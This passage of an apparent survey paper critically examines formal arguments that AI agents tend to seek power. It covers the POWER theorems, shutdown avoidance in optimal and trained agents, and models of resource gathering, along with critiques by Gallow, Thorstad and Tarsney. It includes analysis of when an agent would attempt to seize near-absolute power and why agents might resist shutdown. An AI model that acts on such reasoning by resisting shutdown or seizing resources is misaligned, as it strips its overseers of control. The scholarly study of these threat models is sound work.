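Gathering resources can itself worsen these conditions. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that an AI system that disempowered humans might lose options because it would have fewer agents to interact with. For example, an agent that took every coin in a trading town and drove out the merchants would have the most money but nowhere to spend it. Thorstad argues that an argument for keeping options open is not yet an argument for gathering resources. The step from one to the other needs separate support, and Turner and colleagues offer it only as a conjecture.

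### Ability without a stock

An agent can also have power without owning anything. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if any one of them asked for different toppings, the others would go along. Each can therefore bring about any outcome with certainty, which Tarsney calls absolute power, and none of them needs money to do it.

One could try to fix this by counting skills as resources, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares do. In their model, a technology is a resource that lets an agent turn some resources into others, and the means of space travel are resources that make actions in distant regions possible. But holdings in their model are a set of items, not an amount, so one agent clearly has more than another only if it has everything the other has and something else.

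Suppose one agent has an engine and another has fuel, and reaching a second end state requires both. With independent uniform rewards and perfect patience, an agent with neither item or only one has a POWER of 1/2, while an agent with both has 2/3. Adding up separate prices for the engine and the fuel would turn these holdings into a single number, but it would give each item a value it doesn't have alone.

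Knowledge, such as the code to the safe, can also raise an agent's attainable utility without changing its bank balance. Tarsney argues that free information never shrinks an agent's option set, because the agent can always act as if it had not received it. Skill at finding good policies counts only in the suboptimal version of POWER.

### Locked accounts

Suppose one agent must spend its next ten steps in a waiting room while its five coins are locked in an account. After that, it can stay in the room forever or pay one coin to enter any of five other end states. A second agent is in a similar room with one coin that it can spend now, so it can stay or move to one other end state. The first agent's resource holdings are five times the second's.

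The second agent's POWER is 2/3 whatever its discount rate. The first agent's POWER is an average of what it gets during the wait, which is 1/2, and what it gets afterward, which is the best of six draws, or 6/7:

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\gamma^{10}\right)+\tfrac67\,\gamma^{10}$$

This is about 0.82 when γ is 0.99, 0.62 when γ is 0.9 and barely more than 0.50 when γ is 0.5. The two agents have equal POWER when γ is about 0.93. The locked account gives more POWER than the single coin when γ is higher than that, and less when it is lower. Attainable utility depends on both the goal and the discount rate. An agent that wants to stay where it is loses nothing by having its money locked up.

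### Changing prices

In Levin and Milgrom's model, multiplying all prices and the consumer's wealth by the same number leaves indirect utility unchanged, because she can afford the same bundles. But a count of dollars rises with inflation. Suppose the entry fees in the row of end states double while the agent's holdings go from four coins to six. The agent could enter five end states before and can now enter only four, so its POWER falls from 5/6 to 4/5 even though it has 50% more money.

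Uneven price changes affect some goals more than others. Suppose a person's budget rises from $100 to $110, while a loaf of bread rises from $1 to $1.50 and a book still costs $10. If she wants only bread, she can now buy 73 loaves instead of 100. If she wants only books, she can buy 11 instead of 10. Whether she has gained power on average depends on how much weight each goal gets and on how many loaves count as much as one book.

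These calculations assume that the agent's own purchases don't affect prices. Levin and Milgrom state this assumption, and also assume that every unit of a good costs the same and that the consumer knows what she is buying. The assumption about prices is reasonable for someone buying groceries. But someone who tried to buy every house in a town would probably pay far more for the last house than for the first, so dividing her wealth by today's average price would overstate how many she could buy.

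### Duties and other conditions

An agent can also lose options when it gains resources. Suppose the agent has one coin and can choose between two end states, a castle that is free to enter and a cottage that costs a coin. It then inherits four more coins, on condition that it lives in the castle forever. Its holdings rise from one coin to five, its POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and its attainable utility for living in the cottage falls to zero.

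The *offer* of the inheritance does no such harm if the agent can refuse it and keep the options it already had. The proof at the start therefore applies to resources that the agent can turn down, discard or ignore. An agent can't ignore some resources even when they carry no formal duty. For example, a bag of gold on a lonely road may attract robbers whether or not its owner plans to spend any.

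How an agent got its money may also matter. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. For him, owning a boat after robbing a bank is a different outcome from owning one honestly. The robber's option set therefore doesn't contain the honest person's, and it lacks the outcomes Thorstad most wants to keep.

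### Spending

People usually want money in order to spend it, and spending can lower an agent's holdings and POWER even as the agent gets what it wanted. An agent with one coin wants to be in the one-coin end state. When it pays and enters, its holdings fall from 1 to 0, and its POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because it can no longer choose the free end state. Its attainable utility stays the same if it is perfectly patient. If γ is 0.9 and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in the one-coin end state, its attainable utility rises from 9 to 10 because it no longer has to wait.

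Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example with more steps, called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burned. The agent gains one unit of energy by burning a bit, which destroys it permanently, and uses one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to a region with three 0s and no weight to a region with three unburned bits. Its best strategy is to burn the three bits it doesn't care about and use the energy to turn the three 0s into 1s. It begins and ends with no energy, so comparing its energy before and after would miss the rise in its utility from 0 to 3.

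Counting the agent's energy halfway through would be misleading in a different way. Each burned bit adds to the agent's energy but gives it no new options, because only the final state counts and the agent could have burned the bit later. Burning also rules out every outcome in which that bit survives. Collecting energy therefore increases the agent's holdings, while its attainable utility for any goal about the final state of the bits stays the same or falls.

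### Why no single number is enough

Tarsney proves that no measure, however complicated, can resolve all these conflicts if it must both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and the arithmetic is easiest with four.

Suppose an employer will send a graduate to one of four cities. Under one scheme, she can veto a city, and the other three are then equally likely. Under a second, she can back a city, which then has a 1/2 chance of being chosen, and the others have a 1/6 chance each.

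| How she values the four cities | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with backing |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One at 1, three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Independent uniform values, on average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A graduate who is easy to please prefers the veto because she wants to avoid the one bad city, while a graduate who is hard to please prefers to back a city because she wants the best possible chance of the one good one. Suppose nearly all graduates are easy to please, each city is equally likely to be the one they dislike, and the few remaining graduates cover every other possible set of values. This distribution treats the cities alike and meets Tarsney's other conditions, and nearly everyone chooses the veto. If nearly all graduates are hard to please instead, nearly everyone backs a city.

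Any ranking that puts the veto higher is therefore wrong about the hard-to-please graduates, and one that puts backing higher is wrong about the easy-to-please ones. Ranking the schemes equally is wrong about both groups, because weak convergence would then require graduates to choose each equally often under every distribution. So no complete ranking is even weakly convergent.

A single-number measure ranks any two options or counts them as equal. Tarsney considers one that does not depend on money or rewards. It takes the highest probability that the agent can give each possible event, such as "she goes to the first city or the second", and averages these probabilities over all events. The result is 31/48 for both schemes. Average optimal value with independent uniform utilities is also a tie, as the table shows, and exactly half of the graduates with such utilities would choose each scheme.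 Both ties are right for independent uniform utilities but badly wrong for the other two distributions.

One option is to fix a distribution of goals, but the resulting POWER ranking may not hold for agents whose goals follow a different distribution. Another is to leave some pairs unranked, as Turner and colleagues do when they compare POWER for "most" distributions. Under that comparison, neither scheme has at least as much POWER as the other. Shuffling the graduate's rewards never gives backing the advantage when she is easy to please, and never gives the veto the advantage when she is hard to please.

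Tarsney thinks these gaps matter less for an agent that might gain absolute power. Whatever the agent wants, no position is better than being able to bring about any outcome with certainty, and being *nearly* able to do so is nearly as good. Similarly, Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can't exceed the average, over all goals, of the highest reward in any state, and that it reaches this limit if the agent can get to every state in one step and stay there. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be much less informative about what agents will do in a crowded world where nobody can come close to absolute power, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

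### When holdings are a good proxy

The table compares the measures in each case. It assumes independent uniform rewards and perfect patience unless it gives a discount rate.

| Case | Resource holdings | POWER | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more coin, free to spend or ignore | rise | rises, but by less each time | rises or stays the same |
| Vault or market | vault, 5 to 1 | market, 3/4 to 1/2 | depends on the goal |
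| A new skill that opens an end state | no change | rises | rises or stays the same |
| Five locked coins or one available now | locked coins, 5 to 1 | locked coins only if γ is above about 0.93 | depends on the goal and γ |
| Two extra coins while entry fees double | rise from 4 to 6 | falls from 5/6 to 4/5 | falls or stays the same |
| An inheritance that ties the agent to a castle | rise from 1 to 5 | falls from 2/3 to 1/2 | falls or stays the same |
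| Paying to enter the desired end state | fall from 1 to 0 | falls from 2/3 to 1/2 | stays the same, or rises if γ is below 1 |
| Burning bits for energy | rise | falls or stays the same | falls or stays the same |

Resource holdings are most reliable for comparing an agent with itself. Having more coins can't reduce an agent's POWER or any of its attainable utilities if its skills, its surroundings and the prices it faces stay the same, it is free to leave the extra coins unspent, and its goals don't depend on the coins themselves or on how it got them.

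Comparing two agents by their money requires further conditions. Both must be able to buy the same things at the same prices, access their money about equally quickly, and have similar abilities apart from money. Neither should be rich enough to move prices, and any coins that a rival could use against them must be counted separately. Two healthy shoppers with different budgets in the same supermarket come close to meeting these conditions, but a bedridden heiress and a healthy engineer with no savings don't, because their abilities differ too much.

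Even when all the conditions hold, the count shows only which position has at least as much power as the other. To work out how much more, an observer must also know what is for sale and which goals the agent might have. The observer should also count before the agent starts spending, or include what it has bought. Otherwise, an agent that never finds a use for its money will seem more powerful than one that has just spent its money getting everything it wanted.

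## Whether optimal agents seek POWER

A position can offer more POWER than another without being the better choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues therefore separate whether an action seeks POWER, which depends on the states it leads to, from how often it is the right one to take. An action's *optimality probability* is the chance that it is optimal when someone draws the agent's reward function at random from a distribution 𝒟:

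$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)=\Pr_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[\text{some optimal policy for }R\text{ takes action }a\text{ in state }s\right]$$

In the four-state environment with independent uniform rewards, going right from the junction always seeks more POWER than going down, because room A has a POWER of 2/3 and the dead end has only 1/2.

How often going right is optimal depends on the agent's patience. If d, a and b are the rewards of the dead end, room A and room B, going right is better when

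$$d<(1-\gamma)\,a+\gamma\max(a,b)$$

The right-hand side averages 1/2 + γ/6. Since d is uniform between 0 and 1, this is also the probability that d is smaller and the agent goes right. A very impatient agent is about as likely to go down as right, even though going right seeks more POWER. The probability of going right rises to 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and to 2/3 for a perfectly patient agent.

### Why more options tend to win

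Turner and colleagues prove a general result about pairs of actions. If the visit tallies available after going right include a copy of those available after going down, then for most distributions, going right seeks at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal. As before, a tie counts as "most".

The result has two further conditions. For the claim about POWER, the agent must be unable to return to the junction after going down. For the claim about optimality, going down and going right must be the only ways to reach the states beyond them. The four-state environment meets both conditions.

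Like the earlier proof about POWER, this one swaps rewards, here between the dead end and room A. If the dead end is better than every option on the right, it is better than staying in room A. After the swap, staying in room A is better than the dead end, so going right is best. The swap also turns different reward functions into different reward functions, so every orbit contains at least as many that favor going right as favor going down.

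There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, ½ and 1 to the dead end and the two rooms. When γ is above ½, four of them favor going right and two favor going down. When γ is below ½, three favor each direction.

The copy has to be exact, including its timing. Suppose we add a corridor where the agent can't stop between the junction and room A. The agent can still be in the dead end from the next step onward, but it can't settle anywhere on the right that soon. The visit tallies on the right then no longer include a copy of the one on the left, so the result doesn't apply.

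### Where perfectly patient agents end up

For a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1), one step in a corridor makes no difference. Turner and colleagues have a second theorem for this case, which compares only lasting outcomes. A lasting outcome is the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run, such as all of it in room B or half in each room.

If one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, then for most distributions a perfectly patient agent is at least as likely to find its best outcome in the larger set. The proof again swaps rewards between states. It requires that any lasting outcome outside the two sets that can be the only best choice share no states with the outcomes in them. Otherwise the swap could also change that outcome's value and make it the best.

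A perfectly patient agent therefore tends not to end up in any particular state if it could stay somewhere else instead. It may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room many times without stopping there. But an agent can't pass through a state that it can never leave, so if it tends not to end up there, it tends not to enter. Designers often represent shutdown as such a state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that patient optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

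Their example is Pac-Man, with a ghost just to the player's left. Going left means immediate death and a screen showing the final position, while going right can lead to thousands of other lasting outcomes. Going right is therefore optimal for a perfectly patient player under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score. If there were 1,000 other final screens and the rewards for all 1,001 were drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, immediate death would be best with probability 1/1,001. This depends on the final screens being different states, as Filan's question about the game-over screen showed.

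Exact copies are also hard to find in environments with irregular randomness. If one of two otherwise identical doors sticks one time in a hundred, the outcomes behind the two doors may no longer match. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets to future work.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal agents don't necessarily seek POWER, even though optimality and POWER are both about achieving goals. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. That action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

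These numbers can arise from a ferry trip. From a pier, the agent can sail to an island or straight to a port. It can stay on the island forever or sail on to the port. At the port, it can stay or move to an inland town. Rewards are independent and uniform, and γ = 1.

| First move | Places where the agent can then settle | POWER on arrival | Chance that the move is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the island | island, port, town | 3/4 | 1/3 |
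| To the port | port, town | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The island has more POWER because an agent on the island can also do everything it could do from the port, one step later. But only an agent that likes the island best has a reason to go there, since one that prefers the port or the town should sail there directly.

POWER and optimality probability disagree because POWER averages how much reward the agent can get under each goal, while optimality probability only counts the goals for which a route is optimal. For the third of goals that rank the island highest, being able to settle there adds an average of 1/4 to the reward per step, which raises POWER by 1/12. For the other two thirds, the direct ferry saves one step, which adds nothing to a perfectly patient agent's long-run average reward. The saved step still determines which route is optimal, because Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies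 at γ = 1 as those optimal as γ approaches 1.

A large gain for a few goals can make an action better on average even when it is worse for most goals. If one goal in ten gains 10 from going left and the other nine each gain 1 from going right, left is better on average (1 against 0.9), but right is better for nine goals out of ten. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median.

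POWER and optimality are more likely to coincide when a choice is irreversible. If each option leads to lasting outcomes that the other can't reach, and one option's outcomes include a copy of the other's, a perfectly patient agent tends to choose the option with more outcomes, which also tends to have more POWER. Shutdown often involves such a choice. Gathering supplies before setting out may be more like the trip to the island.

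None of these theorems is about resources. The claim that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense remains a conjecture. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking takes power away from others.

### From optimal policies to retargetable ones

Few real systems act optimally, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that most of the argument doesn't depend on optimality. The paper covers any decision procedure whose settings, such as its utility function, can be changed. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed swap turns every setting that favors the first set into one that favors the second.

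Suppose Pac-Man can die to the ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and that these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that always chooses the *worst* outcome avoids the ghost as often as one that chooses the best:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice of the best outcome | Choice of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | cherry |
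| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | ghost |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | ghost |

Both agents survive in four cases out of six. The result doesn't apply to an agent that dies whatever its settings are, because such an agent is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli also strengthen the conclusion. Suppose n swaps each turn every setting that favors death into one that favors survival, and no two of them ever produce the same setting. Then every orbit has at least n times as many settings that favor survival as death. In the table, n = 2 for the agent that chooses the best outcome, because the ghost's utility can be swapped with either the cherry's or the apple's.

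The prediction depends heavily on whether the shuffled settings attach rewards to actions or to later outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. If the settings attach rewards to the actions themselves, four shuffled settings favor another action for each one that favors climbing down, so the player usually dies. If they attach rewards to where the player ends up much later, the player usually climbs down and lives. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are less worrying for systems that are retargetable only over actions, but think such systems are also less useful.

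Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable over outcomes. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for Atari games, never got out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward could not send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores well might stay in the first room for the key under one reward function and leave for a sword under another. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that sufficiently advanced training would tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. This goes well beyond the theorem. Exploring more rooms shows that an algorithm can learn many behaviors, but not that its designers are equally likely to train each one.

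### Trained agents

Training makes some goals more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether agents would still tend to avoid shutdown after training. They assume that the agent learns a reward function at random from those under which its behavior in training was optimal.

The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. Its behavior in training doesn't constrain the rewards of these new states, so those rewards can be swapped. If shutting down is optimal, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes carrying on optimal. If there are n such states and the agent is patient enough, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or at least 90% when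 n is nine.

This model assumes that rewards are never negative and that the shutdown state gives a reward only once, and both assumptions favor survival. At γ = 0.99, a state that gives a reward of 0.02 at every step has a total discounted value of 2, more than a single reward of 1 for shutting down. If the agent instead received a negative reward at every step it kept running, it could avoid further losses by shutting down.

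The assumption that agents learn a random goal is harder to accept. Krakovna and Kramar cite an experiment with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. But the agent also carried over a simple pattern from training, which would be surprising if it had picked arbitrary rewards for the new states. A forecast about shutdown therefore needs some account of which patterns agents carry over.

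Turner had come to doubt the earlier theory for a related reason. In another note from May 2023, on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he criticized its "cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning". The theorems about optimal policies treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In training, however, rewards adjust a network's behavior, and the resulting network need not try to get reward at all. Turner recommends the work on retargetability as more realistic. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that a trained agent might plan toward goals it represents internally, and that different rewards in training might produce different goals. Their theorems could apply to such an agent, but only if changing its training redirected it from one outcome to another.

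### Whether power is worth pursuing

Some philosophers object to the argument even for ideally rational agents. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the time it would take matters more. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because doing so would delay the delivery.

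One reply is that gaining power would have very little downside for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. Gallow's answer is right about downsides such as delay, but it seems less persuasive about the chance of failure, because greater ability can reduce that chance whatever the agent wants.

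Gallow then assumes that the agent's desires are random. The value it gives each possible world is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric about its average, and the average is the same for every world. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences. If a set of desires favors one act, reflecting every value about the average gives a set that favors the other. Both sets are equally likely, so each act has an even chance of being preferred, even if one preserves the agent's life and the other ends it.

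This is consistent with the theorems about POWER, which compare first moves that leave different numbers of choices open. At the junction, a patient agent has three plans worth considering: go down, go right and stay in room A, or go right and settle in room B. Given any two of these plans, it is equally likely to prefer either. Since two of the three begin by going right, it goes right with probability 2/3. Gallow accepts that there is a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. This bias may favor survival, resources or power in particular decisions, but Gallow doesn't regard it as a general bias toward them.

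Gallow also finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, which can work against seeking power. Suppose an agent has three options. Two have certain outcomes, and the third leads to one of thousands of equally likely outcomes. If each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the gamble is worth about 1/2 to almost any agent. It is the best option only if both certain outcomes are worth less than that, which has probability 1/4. Each certain outcome is best with probability 3/8. An attempt to seize power would be at a similar disadvantage if its results were very unpredictable.

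The third bias Gallow finds is toward keeping one's present desires, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### How much power, and at what cost

Thorstad accepts that power would help many agents achieve their goals, but argues that this is far from enough to predict a catastrophe. Many agents would also have to pursue power, and to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for power, as Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank. Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, had already distinguished between power being useful to agents and agents pursuing it.

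Thorstad adds that the theorems about shutdown address the wrong step in the argument. Resistance to shutdown would make an agent that already wants to disempower people harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why the agent would want to disempower them. An agent may seek POWER only to be better able to save whales. This is a strong objection to inferring catastrophe from the theorems alone, but it leaves a smaller problem. An agent with a slightly mistaken plan for saving whales would be difficult to correct if it resisted shutdown, even if it had no wish to rule anyone.

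Thorstad also doubts that designers will give advanced systems badly mistaken goals, because language models already understand a good deal about what people want. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about how a model would act when it could carry out a plan, and a model can understand what people want without sharing those goals.

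### Tarsney's partial defense

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that agents tend to seek power. His results about option sets don't require discounted rewards or a Markov decision process. He applies them to survival. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so only one probability distribution over outcomes remains open to it. If it survives, it can get the same distribution by doing nothing, or it can act to get others. Survival therefore adds options without removing any, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose to survive.

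Tarsney notes that this argument is somewhat idealized. It requires that staying alive and doing nothing leads to the same outcomes as being destroyed. This may be nearly true for an agent that only wants paperclips. But if an agent cares whether it exists, surviving and doing nothing leads to a different outcome from being destroyed, so survival no longer keeps every outcome available.

Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But Gallow's even odds don't establish such a chance, because they apply to a single choice by an agent with random desires. Tarsney thinks it would be more useful to calculate how often agents would seek power when they were unlikely to succeed and had a lot to lose if they failed.

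His case of near-absolute power suggests how such a calculation might go. Suppose an agent's utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If it could bring about any outcome with probability 0.99, its position would be worth at least 0.99, whatever it wanted. Let u be its expected utility if it leaves things alone, and suppose a failed attempt to gain this power leads to the worst outcome. The attempt is then worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above

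$$\frac{u}{0.99}$$

An agent that expects 0.3 from leaving things alone should make the attempt if its chance of success is above about 30%, while one that expects 0.95 needs a chance above about 96%. This fits Tarsney's view that near-absolute power would tempt most expected utility maximizers unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides of seeking it were very large.

The calculation assumes that the agent judges only the final result. Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks also concern how that result comes about. If an agent most wants a flourishing world in which nobody has seized control, it can't bring that about by seizing control, however much power it gains. Tarsney replies that, if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. The agent might then still be more likely than not to seek power, although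 no theorem could guarantee it. But developers can train an agent to avoid seizing power, and Tarsney offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

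## Whether non-exploitable agents accumulate resources

The argument from needless losses also concludes that capable agents will gather resources, but it starts from trades instead of optimal policies. It has three premises:

1. Sufficiently capable agents are not exploitable.
2. Agents that are not exploitable choose as if they maximized some utility function.
3. Agents that maximize a utility function acquire resources.

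Thornley and Bales dispute the step from avoiding losses to maximizing utility. Even if they are wrong, only the last premise is about acquiring resources. Thornley's summary of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* ends with the conclusion that advanced agents will be coherent. He then remarks that authors typically go on to suggest that such agents will want power and resources. The first premise already involves money, but only as something the agent doesn't lose, which may make the step to wanting resources look smaller than it is.

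### Keeping money and getting more

Like the monk with one bowl, a hermit who keeps $100 in a drawer and refuses every offer, even a free pizza, is safe from exploitation and acquires nothing. He can also count as a utility maximizer, for instance if he prefers his present possessions to any others.

A stricter standard would count the hermit's missed gains as well as his losses, by requiring him to avoid dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it is at least as good for the agent in every case and better in some. If the hermit would like more money, other things being equal, then picking up a $20 bill from his doorstep dominates leaving it there. If he doesn't care about money, picking it up is no better for him than leaving it. An agent that avoids dominated strategies will therefore gather free resources, but only if it wants them.

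An agent that wants a resource may still have good reason not to gather it. Suppose Robert, Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, can apply for a grant of $1 million, enough to save two more lives at $500,000 each. He should apply if the application takes staff time that could have saved one life, but not if it takes time that could have saved three. In both cases he puts the same price on a life and wastes nothing.

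Avoiding waste can still make an agent richer than its rivals. Suppose two traders start with $100 each, and one loses 3% of her money every week in circular trades with strangers. After a year she has about $20.50. The other trader still has $100, but his share of their combined money has risen from 50% to 83%. The richest agents in a market may therefore be unusually careful, even if none of them tried to accumulate anything.

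### The borrowed premise

Wentworth explicitly assumes that the agent wants more of the resource, at least as a means to something else. Without this assumption, we could infer nothing about the pizza customer's preferences among toppings from what the customer pays.

Wentworth defends the assumption by appealing to instrumental convergence, and adds that agents that throw away money or energy will probably achieve less. He describes this argument as intuitive rather than mathematical. It is also close to what the theorems about optimal policies are meant to prove.

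Anyone who used money pumps to show that AI systems will want money would therefore be arguing in a circle. Wentworth instead uses them to work out what an agent values from what it gives up. If there is separate evidence that an agent wants resources, coherence implies that the agent won't squander them. This reasoning works as long as the evidence doesn't itself depend on coherence arguments. The theorems about POWER mostly concern agents that follow optimal policies, and one common reason to expect AI systems to come close to this is that incoherent systems would lose resources they want. If that were the only reason, the POWER and coherence arguments would depend on each other. The 2024 toy theorem avoids this problem because it doesn't mention resources, but it assumes that the agent cares about final states.

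Wentworth also gives a reason to expect competition for resources that is based on the world instead of the agent. Turner quotes it in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (VNM stands for von Neumann–Morgenstern). In a real-time strategy game, players can build, destroy or move almost anything given enough time, but doing so uses resources. The long-run state of the game therefore depends mainly on how much players have of a few resources. Players who want to control the distant future of the game will compete for those resources, whatever their goals.

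Wentworth also sketches how resources might be defined. An agent makes decisions in several settings that affect one another only through a small amount of shared information, and that information describes its resources. For example, a hospital's heart and kidney wards might share nothing but a budget. Any money the heart ward doesn't waste then gives the kidney ward more options. This explains why an agent would save in one place to spend in another, but showing that it would also bring in resources from outside requires a model in which it can.

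### A model of gathering

Benson-Tilsen and Soares provide such a model. Their universe consists of regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. Resources have no value in themselves. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values all of the region's possible states equally.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and also yields new ones. If the plan requires no resources at the start, it is a *free lunch*. Suppose the agent wants to build towers in a city and is indifferent to a nearby desert. If it can put 2 units of energy into solar panels in the desert, get the 2 units back and collect 3 more, the panels are a cheap lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results, which in this example come to the following:

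- If some optimal strategy leaves those 2 units unused, at least one optimal strategy gathers resources in the desert.
- If the desert's energy would let the agent do better in the city than it ever could without it, every optimal strategy gathers resources in the desert.
- This remains true for an agent that cares about the desert, if its gain in the city is larger than the most it could lose in the desert.

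The condition in the last result is

$$U_{\text{with}}>U_{\text{without}}+\Delta$$

Here U_with is the value that the agent can achieve elsewhere with the region's resources, U_without is the most it can achieve elsewhere without them, and Δ is the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. Suppose the best city is worth 14 with the desert's energy and 10 without it, and the desert itself is worth between 0 and 3. The agent gets at least 14 + 0 by gathering energy and at most 10 + 3 by leaving the desert alone, so it gathers. If the desert could be worth as much as 5, leaving it alone might bring 15, and the theorem wouldn't determine whether the agent gathers.

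These results derive resource gathering from goals that don't mention resources, and the proofs don't use exploitability, so they are not circular. They require the agent to have a use for what it gathers, and they show only that it takes at least one action that yields new resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares go further when they write that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", but that conclusion holds only if the agent's wants are hard to satisfy.

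The Bit Universe, where an agent burns bits for energy and uses the energy to turn 0s into 1s, illustrates the difference. Suppose a region the agent doesn't care about has three unburned bits. If the regions it does care about contain at least three 0s, every optimal strategy burns at least two of the three bits. But if those regions contain only one 0 and every other bit there is already a 1, burning one bit is enough, and an optimal strategy can leave the other two alone.

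In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only if it gains more by trading than by taking resources by force. They use this to answer the reassuring prediction that powerful AI systems would trade with people. Another reassuring prediction is that such systems would leave people alone because resources are abundant elsewhere. In the model, that abundance doesn't protect a region if the agent would gain more from the region's resources than it would use up collecting them, though this applies only while the agent still has a use for more.

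Several assumptions make gathering resources easier than it might be in reality. The agent knows the consequences of everything it could do. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by spending a long time gathering first. Thorstad restates the model with utility added up over every time step, in which case delay would reduce total utility. The agent is also separate from the universe it acts on, so the model represents the agent's destruction or improvement only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real algorithm might not find the strategies an ideal maximizer would use.

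Thorstad finds the results about indifference plausible but unsurprising, since people also use up things whose welfare they care little about, such as coffee beans. The harder question is whether agents that do care about people would take enough from them to disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that the designers presumably choose the weights in the Bit Universe and could give a large weight to the region where humans live. The agent would then move resources into that region instead of out of it.

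A large weight on a region would prevent the agent from stripping it to benefit other regions, but it wouldn't make the agent want what the inhabitants want. In the Bit Universe, the agent fills a region it values with 1s, whatever pattern of bits the inhabitants prefer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that human preferences are too complicated for an agent to satisfy by accident. Thorstad is right that this claim goes well beyond their theorems.

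### What the preferences are about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give their agent preferences over final states, but an agent can have preferences over many other things and still avoid exploitation. In *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings*, Turner asks which kinds of coherent preferences favor keeping options open. He starts with an ordering of lotteries that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function represents it. If we swap the labels of two outcomes in the ordering, we can represent the new ordering by swapping the utilities of those outcomes.

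The shuffled versions of an ordering therefore match the shuffled versions of its utility function. If two thirds of the utility functions favor an action, so do two thirds of the orderings. In settings that the POWER-seeking theorems cover, most coherent orderings share the tendencies of most utility functions, where "most" again gives every shuffle equal weight and allows ties. Turner concludes that coherence in these settings is evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open. This tendency disappears if the preferences are about action-observation histories, which record everything the agent does and sees.

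Suppose a machine gives tea for free and coffee for one coin. On the first morning, an agent can take nine coins or leave them. It then presses the tea or coffee button once a day for nine days. Without coins, it gets tea whichever button it presses. Leftover coins are worthless. The table assumes that the agent's values for the possible outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

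| What the agent cares about | Outcomes available with coins | Outcomes available without coins | Chance that the best outcome requires taking the coins | Chance that it requires leaving them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last drink | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The whole sequence of drinks | 512 | 1 | 511/512 | 0 |
| Every drink and every action | 512 | 512 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

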